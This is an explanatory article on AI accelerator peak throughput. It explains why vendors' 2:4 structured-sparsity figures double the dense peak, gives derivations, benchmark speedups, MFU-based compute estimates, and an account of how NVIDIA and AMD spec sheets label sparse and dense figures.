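# Peak accelerator throughput with 2:4 structured sparsity and realised AI throughput

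## What a peak throughput figure counts

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. Their makers rate them by peak throughput, the number of arithmetic operations a chip could complete each second if nothing delayed it. Buyers use the figure to compare chips, and outside researchers use it to estimate how much computation went into a model.

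For many accelerators, the published peak figure is twice what the chip can reach on ordinary matrices. The American company NVIDIA's product page for the H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), lists 1,979 TFLOP/s, or trillion operations per second, for 16-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists 989 for the same chip in its table *Chip Specifications*. Both are correct, but NVIDIA's figure applies when at least two of every four consecutive values in one of the matrices are zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, and it includes the multiplications the chip skips.

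A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and one PFLOP/s is 10^15. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the amount and the rate, so it is useful to check which one a document means. It is also useful to check the precision, the number of bits each value takes up. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, double its 16-bit figure, and this doubling is separate from the one due to sparsity.

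An AI accelerator's work is mostly matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a dot product, calculated by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adding up the results. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns, and the second has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and K additions, so the total is 2 × M × K × N operations. In a neural network, one matrix usually holds the data passing through and the other holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense calculation performs all of these operations, whatever the values. A sparse matrix contains many zeros, and since multiplying by zero adds nothing to the sum, suitable hardware can skip some of the operations.

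### Deriving the dense peak

The 989 figure follows from three properties of the chip: how many arithmetic units it has, how many operations each performs per clock cycle, and how fast the clock runs. The relevant units are tensor cores, which NVIDIA (2022) describes as specialised cores for multiplying matrices and accumulating the results. Other makers have equivalents under other names. NVIDIA groups its tensor cores into larger blocks called streaming multiprocessors.

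The A100, the H100's predecessor, makes a good first case. According to NVIDIA (2020), it has 108 multiprocessors with four tensor cores each, and every tensor core performs 256 multiply-adds per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. A multiply-add counts as two operations. As a contributor to NVIDIA's developer forum explained in the thread *A100*, half of the chip's rating is for multiplications and half for additions. The clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz, or 1.41 billion cycles per second, so:

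108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 × 10^9 ≈ 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is the 312 TFLOP/s on the A100's specification sheet, where NVIDIA prints 624 beside it for sparse matrices.

The H100 in its SXM version, the module for large servers, has 132 multiprocessors, again with four tensor cores each. NVIDIA doubled the rate per multiprocessor, which makes 512 multiply-adds per tensor core per cycle. With the 1.83 GHz clock in the reference note *peak FLOPS*, the same multiplication gives:

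132 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Nothing in this product refers to zeros. It is the H100's dense peak, the most it can do when it skips no operation. (NVIDIA's launch article in 2022 had round figures of 1,000 dense and 2,000 sparse, which the company marked as preliminary.)

The formula also works for other chips. In another forum thread, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a contributor checked it on three of them by dividing each chip's advertised peak by its operations per cycle, and got a plausible clock speed each time.

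| Chip | Multiprocessors | Tensor cores in each | Multiply-adds per core per cycle | Clock (GHz) | Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 80 | 8 | 64 | 1.53 | 125 |
| A100 | 108 | 4 | 256 | 1.41 | 312 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 4 | 512 | 1.62 | 756 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4 | 512 | 1.83 | 989 |

Cards with the same chip name can have different peaks. In the two H100 rows, the PCIe card's dense peak is about a quarter lower because it has fewer active multiprocessors and a slower clock.

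### Why real work runs below the dense peak

The derivation assumes that every tensor core has new numbers to multiply on every cycle and runs at the highest rated clock speed. Real workloads don't keep every core supplied on every cycle or sustain that clock speed.

Memory is often the tighter limit. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* divides programs into compute-bound ones, which are limited by arithmetic speed, and memory-bound ones, which have to wait for data. Which group a program falls into depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it moves. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to run its tensor cores at their dense peak. Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes (two matrices in and one out, at two bytes per entry), which comes to n/3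 operations per byte. That is 1,365 for n = 4,096, well above the 295 needed, but only 171 for n = 512. In the smaller case, if the data has to come from main memory, the H100 cannot exceed about 570 TFLOP/s, whatever the software.

The shape of a matrix multiplication affects throughput for a related reason. When the inner dimension K is short, the multiplication does little arithmetic relative to the fixed time it spends starting up, loading the first values and writing out the results. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* reports that, on the same recent AMD chip, the throughput of the company's tuned library rose from 271 TFLOP/s at a K of 256 to 410 at 512 and 578 at 1,024.

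Training a large model spreads the work over many chips, which must repeatedly exchange results over links slower than each chip's own memory. The H100's NVLink connection carries 900 billion bytes per second, a little over a quarter of the speed of the chip's memory. Programmers try to overlap these transfers with arithmetic, but tensor cores sit idle when they can't, or when one chip finishes early and has to wait for another.

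NVIDIA also calculates its peaks at the boost clock, a speed that power limits may prevent the chip from holding under heavy load. AMD warns that the theoretical maxima in its *System Speed-of-Light* use the highest achievable clock, which may not be realistic for every workload. *peak FLOPS* gives an example from High-Performance Linpack, the benchmark that ranks supercomputers. For that benchmark, NVIDIA used to calculate the A100's peak from 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could sustain at its power limit, rather than from the boost clock of 1,410 MHz. The supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz, which understated the peak and made the same measured speed look about 29 percent more efficient than it would against the boost clock. Even without sparsity, an efficiency percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak was used to calculate it.

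Timings in NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* give an idea of how close current chips come to their peak throughput. They cover the general matrix multiplications (GEMMs) in a model with about five billion weights, one layer of which needs about 19.2 trillion operations per training step. The B300, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, took 12.8 milliseconds to do these in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1,500 TFLOP/s. That is about two thirds of its dense peak, if the peak is similar to the 2,250 TFLOP/s that SemiAnalysis lists for the B200, from the same generation. The H200 NVL, a card from the H100's generation, took 32 milliseconds, or about 600 TFLOP/s. That is about 72 percent of its dense peak, if it shares the limit of the H100's NVL version. These timings are for matrix multiplications with large, convenient shapes, and exclude communication and all other work in a training step.

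The tutorial also shows how a doubled peak can overstate the actual speedup. The H200's tensor cores are rated for twice as much throughput in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. With one common 8-bit method, NVIDIA found that multiplications ran 1.90 times as fast when it excluded the time spent converting the numbers, and 1.58 times as fast when it included this conversion, which real training requires.

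Whole workloads show a wider gap. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the B200 with the H200. The B200's dense 16-bit peak is about 2.3 times the H200's, but the B200 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1.55 times as fast and the image classifier ResNet-50 1.85 times as fast. Both models are small by current standards and may not use the B200 fully, so the shortfall could well be smaller for frontier models. Peak figures can also mislead in comparisons between makers. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reported on five months of testing AMD's MI300X and concluded that its specifications, which looked far better than NVIDIA's, did not represent the performance that users could expect.

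AMD has since moved towards publishing more than one number. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on the company's engineering blog, distinguishes the theoretical peak from "Max-Achievable FLOPs", the best speed a chip sustains when engineers search a range of matrix sizes. Masters wrote in 2025 that the gap between the two had widened on modern hardware. In October 2026 he added "Typical Attained FLOPs", an average over a set of matrix sizes fixed in advance. This figure is harder to inflate because testers can't pick the best size afterwards.

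### Utilisation and estimates of training compute

The usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It is the rate of arithmetic the model requires at the observed training speed, divided by the combined peak throughput of the chips. Arithmetic that the software repeats to save memory keeps the chips busy but is not counted in the numerator.

Calculating the numerator requires the number of operations per token (a word or piece of a word). The common rule for training is six operations per parameter (roughly, per weight), which follows from the 2 × M × K × N formula. Suppose a layer processes M tokens through a weight matrix with K × N entries. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2 × M × K × N operations, or two per weight per token. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the layer, takes two more matrix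 multiplications. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to earlier layers, and the other calculates how the error depends on the weights. Each has the same three dimensions as the forward multiplication in a different order, so each also takes two operations per weight per token, bringing the total to six.

NVIDIA's five-billion-weight example bears this out. Its 24 layers contain about 4.83 billion weights in their main matrices, and each step processes 15,872 tokens. Six times the product is 4.6 × 10^14 operations, which matches the tutorial's layer-by-layer total. (NVIDIA prints that total as "460 TFLOPS per step", a case of the rate's name on an amount.)

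The rule's main omission is the part of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, that multiplies data by data without using weights. In this example the sequences are 512 tokens long, and the omission is about 2 percent of the main total if one counts every pair of tokens. It would be about a third at 8,192 tokens, so six per parameter is an undercount for long texts.

Two methods of estimating a model's training compute follow:

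- The operation-counting estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. It requires the size of the model and of its training data.
- The hardware-based estimate is chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation. It requires facts about the data centre and a figure for MFU.

A model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 1,000 H100s at 3.3 million tokens per second requires 6 × 20 billion × 3.3 million ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The chips have a combined dense peak of 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so MFU is 40 percent. After 30 days the model has seen about 8.6 trillion tokens. Estimating total compute from parameters and tokens gives about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, as does multiplying peak throughput by MFU and training time. The two estimates must agree because the 40 percent was calculated from the same run's token rate. An outsider often borrows the utilisation figure from another run, and it is then valid only with the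 kind of peak, dense or sparse, used to calculate it. Multiplying the 40 percent by the H100's sparse peak would double the estimate.

MFU can also vary on the same chip. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* (Lowman, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of more than 25 percent across ten workloads on NVIDIA's B200 and GB300 systems from changes to configuration and software. Their employer, Lambda, rents out such systems and has an interest in the result, but gains of that size are a good reason to treat any assumed utilisation as a range.

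### Three counts for a product with zeros

For dense models, the meaning of "operation" is clear enough. When some weights are zero, there are three ways to count operations, and a single dot product is enough to show the difference. Let the weights be 3, 0, 0, 2 and the data 5, 1, 4, 2. The dot product is 3 × 5 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 19.

Executed operations are those the hardware carries out. For four weights, two of them zero, a chip that doesn't skip the zeros executes eight operations (four multiplications and four additions), while a chip that skips them executes four. Dense-equivalent operations are those that a model of the same shape would need if none of its weights were zero, and nonzero operations are those that involve nonzero weights. In this example, there are eight dense-equivalent operations and four nonzero operations on any chip.

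A chip that skips zeros can still execute more operations than the nonzero ones. Hardware for 2:4 sparsity reserves two places for every four weights, so if only one of the four is nonzero, the chip fills the other place with a zero and multiplies by it anyway.

| Weights | Chip | Executed | Dense-equivalent | Nonzero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 0, 0, 2 | Skips nothing | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3, 0, 0, 2 | Skips two of every four | 4 | 8 | 4 |
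| 3, 0, 0, 0 | Skips two of every four | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s figure counts dense-equivalent operations. On weights with the 2:4 pattern, the chip still executes at most 989 trillion operations per second, and as *peak FLOPS* also notes, it does not do twice as much arithmetic. The other half of the figure counts multiplications by zero, and their accompanying additions, which the chip skips.

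## How 2:4 sparsity doubles the figure in hardware

The A100, released in 2020, was the first NVIDIA chip with tensor cores that could skip zeros. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the format and the circuit. NVIDIA employees wrote the paper, but independent measurements have since confirmed its main points.

The circuit supports 2:4 sparsity in only one of the two matrices, which in a neural network is normally the weight matrix. The other matrix, which holds the activations (the data passing through the layer), stays dense, as does the result.

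The groups of four must also run in the right direction. *Compression Trinity* (2026) specifies the reduction dimension, which is the inner dimension K along which a dot product adds up its terms. All four products in such a group go into the same sum, so the chip can leave out the zero ones without affecting anything else. If a group ran the other way, its four weights would go into four different sums. (This causes trouble in training, where the backward pass uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped.)

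### One row of weights

Suppose a trained layer has a row of eight weights. The simplest way to prune it is to keep the two weights with the largest absolute values in each group of four and set the other two to zero. Mishra and colleagues found this method sufficient.

| | Group 1 | | | | Group 2 | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
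| Original weights | 6 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Pruned weights | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Activations | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Software then compresses the row by storing the four remaining weights (6, 5, −4 and 3), each with a 2-bit index that identifies which of the four positions in its group it came from. The indices are 0 and 3 for the first group and 1 and 2 for the second.

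When the tensor core multiplies the row, it uses the indices to pick out the matching activations: 2 and 3 from the first group, 1 and 5 from the second. It ignores the other four. The result is:

6 × 2 + 5 × 3 + (−4) × 1 + 3 × 5 = 38

Multiplying the whole pruned row, zeros included, also gives 38, but takes eight multiply-adds instead of four. The original row gives 37, and the difference comes from pruning, which changes the model. Compressing the pruned row and skipping its zeros does not change the result.

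### What the indices cost

In 16-bit arithmetic, compression shrinks a group of four weights from 4 × 16 = 64 bits to 36, with 2 × 16 bits for the values and 2 × 2 bits for the indices, which saves about 44 percent. In 8-bit arithmetic, the group shrinks from 32 bits to 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20, which saves about 38 percent. The indices are the same size at either precision, so they offset a larger share of the saving when the values are smaller.

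These ratios also limit the speedup when a layer processes only a few tokens at a time, because the chip then spends most of its time reading weights from memory and halving the arithmetic does little. At best, sparsity speeds up the reading by 64/36, or 1.78×, in 16-bit arithmetic and by 32/20, or 1.6×, in 8-bit. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup close to the 8-bit limit on an A100. In matrix multiplications with 64 tokens and the layer shapes of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters, the 2:4 versions ran 1.53 times as fast as the dense ones.

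### A dense-equivalent rate

The best evidence on what the doubled peak counts comes from timing individual tensor core instructions. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports such timings for 16-bit values on an A100. The dense instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block of weights by a 16 × 8 block of activations, which takes 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 multiply-adds. The sparse instruction handles a 16 × 32 block of weights, which would take 4,096 multiply-adds if multiplied densely. But the compressed block contains only 16 × 16 stored values, so the chip still does 2,048.

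Both instructions took about 25 clock cycles to complete. With enough of them running at once to keep the tensor cores busy, Sun and colleagues measured 1,004 multiply-adds per cycle per multiprocessor for the dense instruction and 1,979 for the sparse one. (The sparse figure has the same digits as the H100's advertised peak by coincidence.) The sparse figure includes the half of the multiply-adds that the hardware skips. Without them, the rate is about 990, slightly less than the dense rate.

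These measurements confirm that the sparse peak is a dense-equivalent rate. In the formula for the A100's peak, counting the skipped operations amounts to replacing 256 multiply-adds per tensor core per cycle with 512:

108 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.41 × 10^9 ≈ 624 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The gain is real for a model whose weights have the 2:4 pattern. Such a model could get through a layer in half the time, which for the user is as good as a chip twice as fast. A model with ordinary weights can't use the extra 312 TFLOP/s.

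Sun and colleagues also inferred from the equal timings that the circuit that selects activations is probably a permanent part of the tensor core's pipeline, so dense data passes through it too. Skipping zeros therefore raises the number of results per second but doesn't make any single instruction finish sooner.

### Why the zeros have to follow a pattern

Model developers would find it more convenient if the hardware could skip zeros wherever they occur, because pruning usually damages a model less when any weight can be removed. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which unrestricted pruning shrank a network nearly 13-fold with no loss of accuracy. But they also report that such pruning gives a negligible speedup on GPUs, and sometimes a slowdown, even when it removes 95 percent of the weights.

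The 2:4 pattern fixes the number of stored values per group partly because a tensor core does a fixed amount of work in each cycle. With exactly two stored values per group, every part of the core does the same number of multiplications and finishes at the same time. If some groups had four nonzero weights and others had none, parts of the core would sit idle while others finished.

The 2:4 pattern also makes data easier to find. Since compression halves every row, the chip can calculate where a value is stored without looking anything up, and can read memory in large, regular pieces. Formats for scattered zeros have to record the full position of each value. NVIDIA noted in a 2020 presentation that these records can take up twice as much space as the nonzero weights. This happens, for example, when each 8-bit weight needs a 16-bit column number. The chip also has to read the position before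 it can fetch the matching activation, which adds delay. *VENOM* (2023), which proposes a more flexible format for the same hardware, likewise attributes the difficulty of reaching the theoretical peak to irregular matrices.

A row of weights can have many zeros and still not qualify for the 2:4 circuit. If each weight has an even chance of being zero, a group of four has a 5 in 16 chance of breaking the pattern, so a row of 4,096 weights will almost certainly contain hundreds of groups that break it. Even if 90 percent of the weights are zero at random, a row of that length has about four such groups on average, and only about one row in 45 has none.

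Shao and colleagues found a way to run patterns with fewer zeros on the same circuit. In a 6:8 pattern, only two of every eight weights have to be zero. Their software covers each group of eight with three overlapping windows of four (positions 0 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 7) and assigns each nonzero weight to a window that has room for it. Each window holds two nonzero weights, so three windows hold all six. The group now takes up twelve positions instead of eight, which makes the row 1.5 times as long and limits the speedup to 2/1.5, or 1.33×. The row gets longer as the number of zeros falls, and a row with no zeros would double in length and gain no speed.

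### Measured speedups of single multiplications

Mishra and colleagues compared cuSPARSELt, NVIDIA's library for 2:4 matrices, with NVIDIA's library for dense ones on an A100. They reported speedups of nearly 2× for the largest 8-bit multiplications, and less for smaller ones.

NVIDIA published weaker 16-bit results for the four main layer shapes of BERT-Large, an early language model, with speedups between 1.3× and 1.6×. The fastest of the four went from 211 TFLOP/s dense to 339 with sparsity. The other three reached between 242 and 270 with sparsity, below the A100's dense peak of 312, even counting the skipped operations.

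Shao and colleagues have the widest set of measurements, from multiplying square matrices on six NVIDIA chips with the fastest algorithm they could find in each of the sparse and dense libraries. The table gives a selection of their speedups, where a value below 1 means the sparse version was slower. BF16 is a 16-bit format, FP8 is 8-bit floating point and INT8 is 8-bit integers. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and the GB10 is the chip in a small desktop computer.

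| Chip and format | n = 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, BF16 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| A100, INT8 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 2.06 | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| H100, BF16 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| H100, FP8 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| B200, BF16 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| B200, FP8 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 1.85 |
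| RTX 4090, BF16 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| GB10, BF16 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On the data-centre chips, sparsity starts to speed up multiplication somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 rows, and 16-bit speedups above that size are mostly around 1.5× or 1.6×. These speedups don't clearly improve from one generation to the next. The RTX 4090 reaches the full 2×. A likely reason is that gaming cards run this kind of multiplication at half the rate their tensor cores could otherwise manage, which makes it easier to keep the cores supplied with data.

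A speedup depends on the dense baseline as much as on the sparse circuit, so it helps to convert these timings into rates. The H100's best sparse result in BF16, at n = 4,096, is about 730 dense-equivalent TFLOP/s. That is below the dense peak of even the slower PCIe version of the H100, and less than half of that version's sparse peak. The B200's best result was about 2,700 TFLOP/s, 20 percent above its dense peak of 2,250 and 60 percent of its sparse peak.

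The dense baseline also explains the speedups above 2×. In INT8 at n = 8,192, NVIDIA's dense library reached only about 58 percent of the A100's dense peak, while the sparse library reached a slightly higher share of the sparse peak. On the B200, Shao and colleagues measured an INT8 speedup of 6.47×, which they attributed to NVIDIA not yet having tuned its dense library for that format. The dense multiplication took 1,180 microseconds in INT8 and 340 in FP8, though both formats use eight bits.

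### What keeps the speedup below 2×

Sparsity halves the arithmetic but compresses only one of the three matrices moved to or from memory. For square 16-bit matrices, memory traffic falls from 6n² bytes to about 5.1n². On an H100 that has to fetch everything from main memory, this limits the speedup to about 1.17× at n = 512 and 1.35× at n = 1,024. At the larger size, memory bandwidth limits only the sparse multiplication, and the dense one can run at full speed. Memory is fast enough for the full 2× only from roughly n = 1,500. These limits would be looser if data were already in the chip's caches. However, fixed overheads, such as starting the calculation, don't shrink with the arithmetic and can make small sparse multiplications slower than dense ones.

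For large matrices, power is a more important limit. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports tests on the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. When the matrices contained only zeros, which takes little power, sparse instructions ran at 1,476 TFLOP/s and dense ones at 732, a full doubling. The tensor core multiplied these stored zeros like any other number. With random values, the speedup was 1.91×. When the test ran continuously, the card reached its 350-watt limit and slowed its clock to 1,290 MHz for dense instructions and 1,170 MHz for sparse ones. The speedup then fell to 1.82×, and the difference in clock speed accounts for all of the shortfall from 2×.

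In the same study, the A100 drew 216 watts on sparse instructions and 188 on dense ones. The extra power makes sense, because sparse instructions do as much real arithmetic per cycle as dense ones and also handle twice as many activations.

Data movement inside the chip also reduces the speedup. On the H800, an instruction can read its weights either from registers, the storage closest to the tensor cores, or from the larger shared memory. When the weights are in shared memory, the sparse instruction reads twice as much weight data as it uses and discards the rest. It therefore takes 144 cycles instead of 128, which on its own would reduce the speedup from 2× to 1.78×. The measured speedup was about 1.8×.

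Software can lose much more than that if it uses the wrong instruction. The H800 still accepts the instructions used on the A100, but with these, sparsity gave only 1.42× on average. On the A100, a sparse instruction for smaller blocks reaches about 1,300 multiply-adds per cycle instead of 2,000. Sun and colleagues found no such problem on a gaming card of the same generation and noted that NVIDIA does not document the reason.

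### AMD's version and other formats

AMD's MI300 chips support the same pattern. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) tested it on the MI300A in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*. As on the A100, a sparse instruction covers twice as many multiply-adds as a dense one in the same number of cycles. But the clock ran 9 to 21 percent slower during sparse instructions, so the actual speedup was between 1.57× and 1.84×. Power limits are a plausible cause, though the researchers did not measure power in those runs.

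AMD's library for sparse multiplication, hipSPARSELt, lost the rest of the gain. It beat the dense library at only 8 of the 25 matrix shapes in the main test, and the best speedup in any test was about 1.2×. According to the chip's performance counters, the library often didn't supply data to the matrix units fast enough. The share of time they were busy was only 46 percent of the share in the dense case. Because they cover twice as many operations per busy cycle with sparse matrices, the resulting speed is about 0.92× the dense speed, a slight slowdown. When eight multiplications shared the chip, sparse ones ran 1.39 times as fast as dense ones, but Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran considered only the direction of this effect reliable.

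They also timed the preparation. For a weight matrix of 4,096 × 11,008, pruning took 693 microseconds and compression 396. If the sparse multiplication then ran 1.2 times as fast as a dense one at 565 TFLOP/s, close to the chip's measured best in 16-bit arithmetic, the layer would have to process about 41,000 tokens to earn that time back. This hardly matters for a finished model, whose weights stay the same for months. But software has to repeat the compression whenever the weights change. (NVIDIA says that compression takes less than 5 percent as long as the multiplication in its own example.)

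Anyone who relies on the hipSPARSELt library cannot reach the MI300A's sparse peak in 8-bit floating point. The chip has an instruction for sparse operations in this format, but the library returned an error when Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran tried to use it.

The pattern can also vary with precision. For TF32, a format the A100 uses to speed up work on 32-bit numbers, Mishra and colleagues give a 1:2 pattern, with one zero in every pair. Half the weights are still zero, but the zeros in four consecutive weights can be arranged in only four ways, compared with six for 2:4, because they can't both be in the same pair.

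Sparse multiplication in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell generation, looks less mature. NVIDIA's instruction-set manual, *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, omits it from a list of features that related Blackwell chips share, so a program that uses it on one chip may not run on another. In Shao and colleagues' tests on the B200, sparse FP4 multiplication was 16 to 25 percent slower than dense from n = 2,048 upwards. This comparison may be unreliable, because the dense timing at n = 16,384 implies about 12,900 TFLOP/s, while four times the chip's 16-bit dense peak is only 9,000.

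## How spec sheets and system announcements present the doubled figure

In the 16-bit row of the A100's datasheet, NVIDIA lists the dense peak of 312 TFLOP/s first, then 624 with an asterisk and the footnote "With sparsity". On its technical blog, NVIDIA called the larger numbers "effective" TFLOPS. For the H100, NVIDIA lists only the larger numbers, with 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit row and a footnote that specifications are "1/2 lower without sparsity".

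NVIDIA has since changed its practice again. The page for its eight-GPU HGX boards covers two Blackwell chips (the B200 and the later B300, or Blackwell Ultra) and their successor, Rubin. For the Blackwell chips, the 4-bit row gives both figures, sparse first, while the 8-bit and 16-bit rows give only the sparse one. For Rubin, the 8-bit and 16-bit rows give dense figures, and 4-bit arithmetic has two rows, a sparse one labelled "inference" and a dense one labelled "training".

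AMD has presented its dense and sparse figures more consistently. Its MI300X datasheet has a dense column followed by a sparse one. For the MI455X, launched in July 2026, AMD lists the sparse 16-bit peak on a separate line below the dense one.

The table gives all figures in PFLOP/s per chip, so the HGX figures are divided by eight. Parentheses mark dense peaks that NVIDIA does not print and that readers have to calculate by halving the sparse peak.

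| Chip | Format | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Printed first | Maker's wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 16-bit | 0.312 | 0.624 | Dense | "With sparsity" |
| H100 SXM | 16-bit | (0.989) | 1.979 | Sparse only | "Shown with sparsity" |
| H100 SXM | 8-bit | (1.979) | 3.958 | Sparse only | "Shown with sparsity" |
| B200 (HGX) | 16-bit | (2.25) | 4.5 | Sparse only | "Dense is ½ sparse spec shown" |
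| B200 (HGX) | 4-bit | 9 | 18 | Sparse | Footnote gives the order |
| B300 (HGX) | 16-bit | (2.25) | 4.5 | Sparse only | "Dense is ½ sparse spec shown" |
| B300 (HGX) | 4-bit | 13.5 | 18 | Sparse | Footnote gives the order |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 | – | Dense only | "Dense specification" |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 | – | Dense only | "Dense specification" |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 50 | Sparse | "NVFP4 Inference specification is sparse" |
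| MI300X | 16-bit | 1.307 | 2.615 | Dense | "with sparsity" |
| MI300X | 8-bit | 2.615 | 5.230 | Dense | "with sparsity" |
| MI455X | 16-bit | 5.0 | 10.1 | Dense | "with Structured Sparsity" |
| MI455X | 8-bit | 20.1 | – | Dense only | Unmarked |
| MI455X | 4-bit | 40.3 | – | Dense only | Unmarked |

(The last two rows are presumably dense, since AMD labels its sparse 16-bit figure.)

The change of practice makes NVIDIA's own generations hard to compare. The HGX page lists 32 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for eight Rubin chips and 36 for eight B200s, but the Rubin figure is dense and the B200 figure is sparse. The dense figure for the B200s is 18, so Rubin is about 1.8 times as fast, although the listed figures make it look slower. In 8-bit arithmetic, the listed figures of 140 and 72 understate Rubin's lead, because the dense figure for the B200s is 36.

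### Where halving gives the wrong answer

Halving the sparse figure gives the correct dense figure for the H100, B200 and B300 in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but not for the B300 in 4-bit arithmetic. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, the company's chip comparison table lists Blackwell at 10 PFLOP/s dense and 20 sparse, and Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, at 15 dense and 20 sparse. Halving the B300's sparse figure therefore gives 10 PFLOP/s, a third below its listed dense rate.

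The opposite mistake is to double the dense figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* listed the new chip at "15/30 petaflops" for dense and sparse, which was a reasonable guess at launch but overstates the sparse peak by 50%. The unusual ratio can confuse specialists too. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, reverses the figures for the HGX version, listing 18 PFLOP/s as dense and 14 as sparse.

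Lockwood's notes also list two versions of the B300. The one in NVIDIA's GB300 racks has the 15 and 20 PFLOP/s given above, while the HGX version has about 14 and 18. The B200 varies in the same way. NVIDIA lists its GB200 "superchip", a module with two Blackwell GPUs, at 20 PFLOP/s dense in 4-bit arithmetic. That is 10 per GPU, compared with 9 on an HGX board.

Rubin's 4-bit figures are 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training, a ratio of 1.43, so halving the larger figure gives 25 rather than the dense 35. In early 2026 it was unclear whether the 50 was sparse. A brochure from the server maker Gigabyte (2026) marks the training figure as dense and leaves the inference figure unmarked. Lockwood listed the 50 as sparse but wrote "I assume". Before the launch, SemiAnalysis had also treated it as sparse in *Another Giant Leap*, with a dense peak of 33.3. By June, NVIDIA had confirmed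 that the 50 was sparse in a footnote to the Vera Rubin datasheet, and its page for the Rubin rack now marks both figures.

### What Rubin's inference figure rests on

The same datasheet attributes the 50 PFLOP/s to "adaptive compression", which sounds different from 2:4 sparsity. In *What Happens to FlashAttention When Vera Rubin Ships?*, minseoc03 guessed that the chip would detect and skip zeros wherever they occurred, without forcing any value to zero. NVIDIA's later descriptions contradict that guess.

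In July 2026, NVIDIA explained how the feature works in attention. Rubin first uses dense multiplication on two matrices, Q and K, to produce scores that compare each token with the others. It then compresses the scores to a 2:4 form and applies softmax only to the scores it kept. Softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Rubin then multiplies these weights by a third matrix, V, with sparse instructions. V and the output stay dense, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

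The pattern is therefore still 2:4, but the chip applies it to activations while the model runs. On earlier chips, developers normally pruned the weights beforehand. NVIDIA described extending the idea to other layers in a talk at the Hot Chips conference in August. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the format is more general than the earlier sparse NVFP4 and skips near-zero values throughout the transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. Users turn it on with a flag in the inference software.

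Unlike skipping a true zero, dropping a near-zero value slightly changes the result. Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s figure therefore assumes an approximation as well as a sparsity pattern, and a user who leaves the flag off should plan with 35 PFLOP/s. The datasheet gives no reason why the gain is 1.43× instead of 2×.

### Headlines that combine sparsity with other gains

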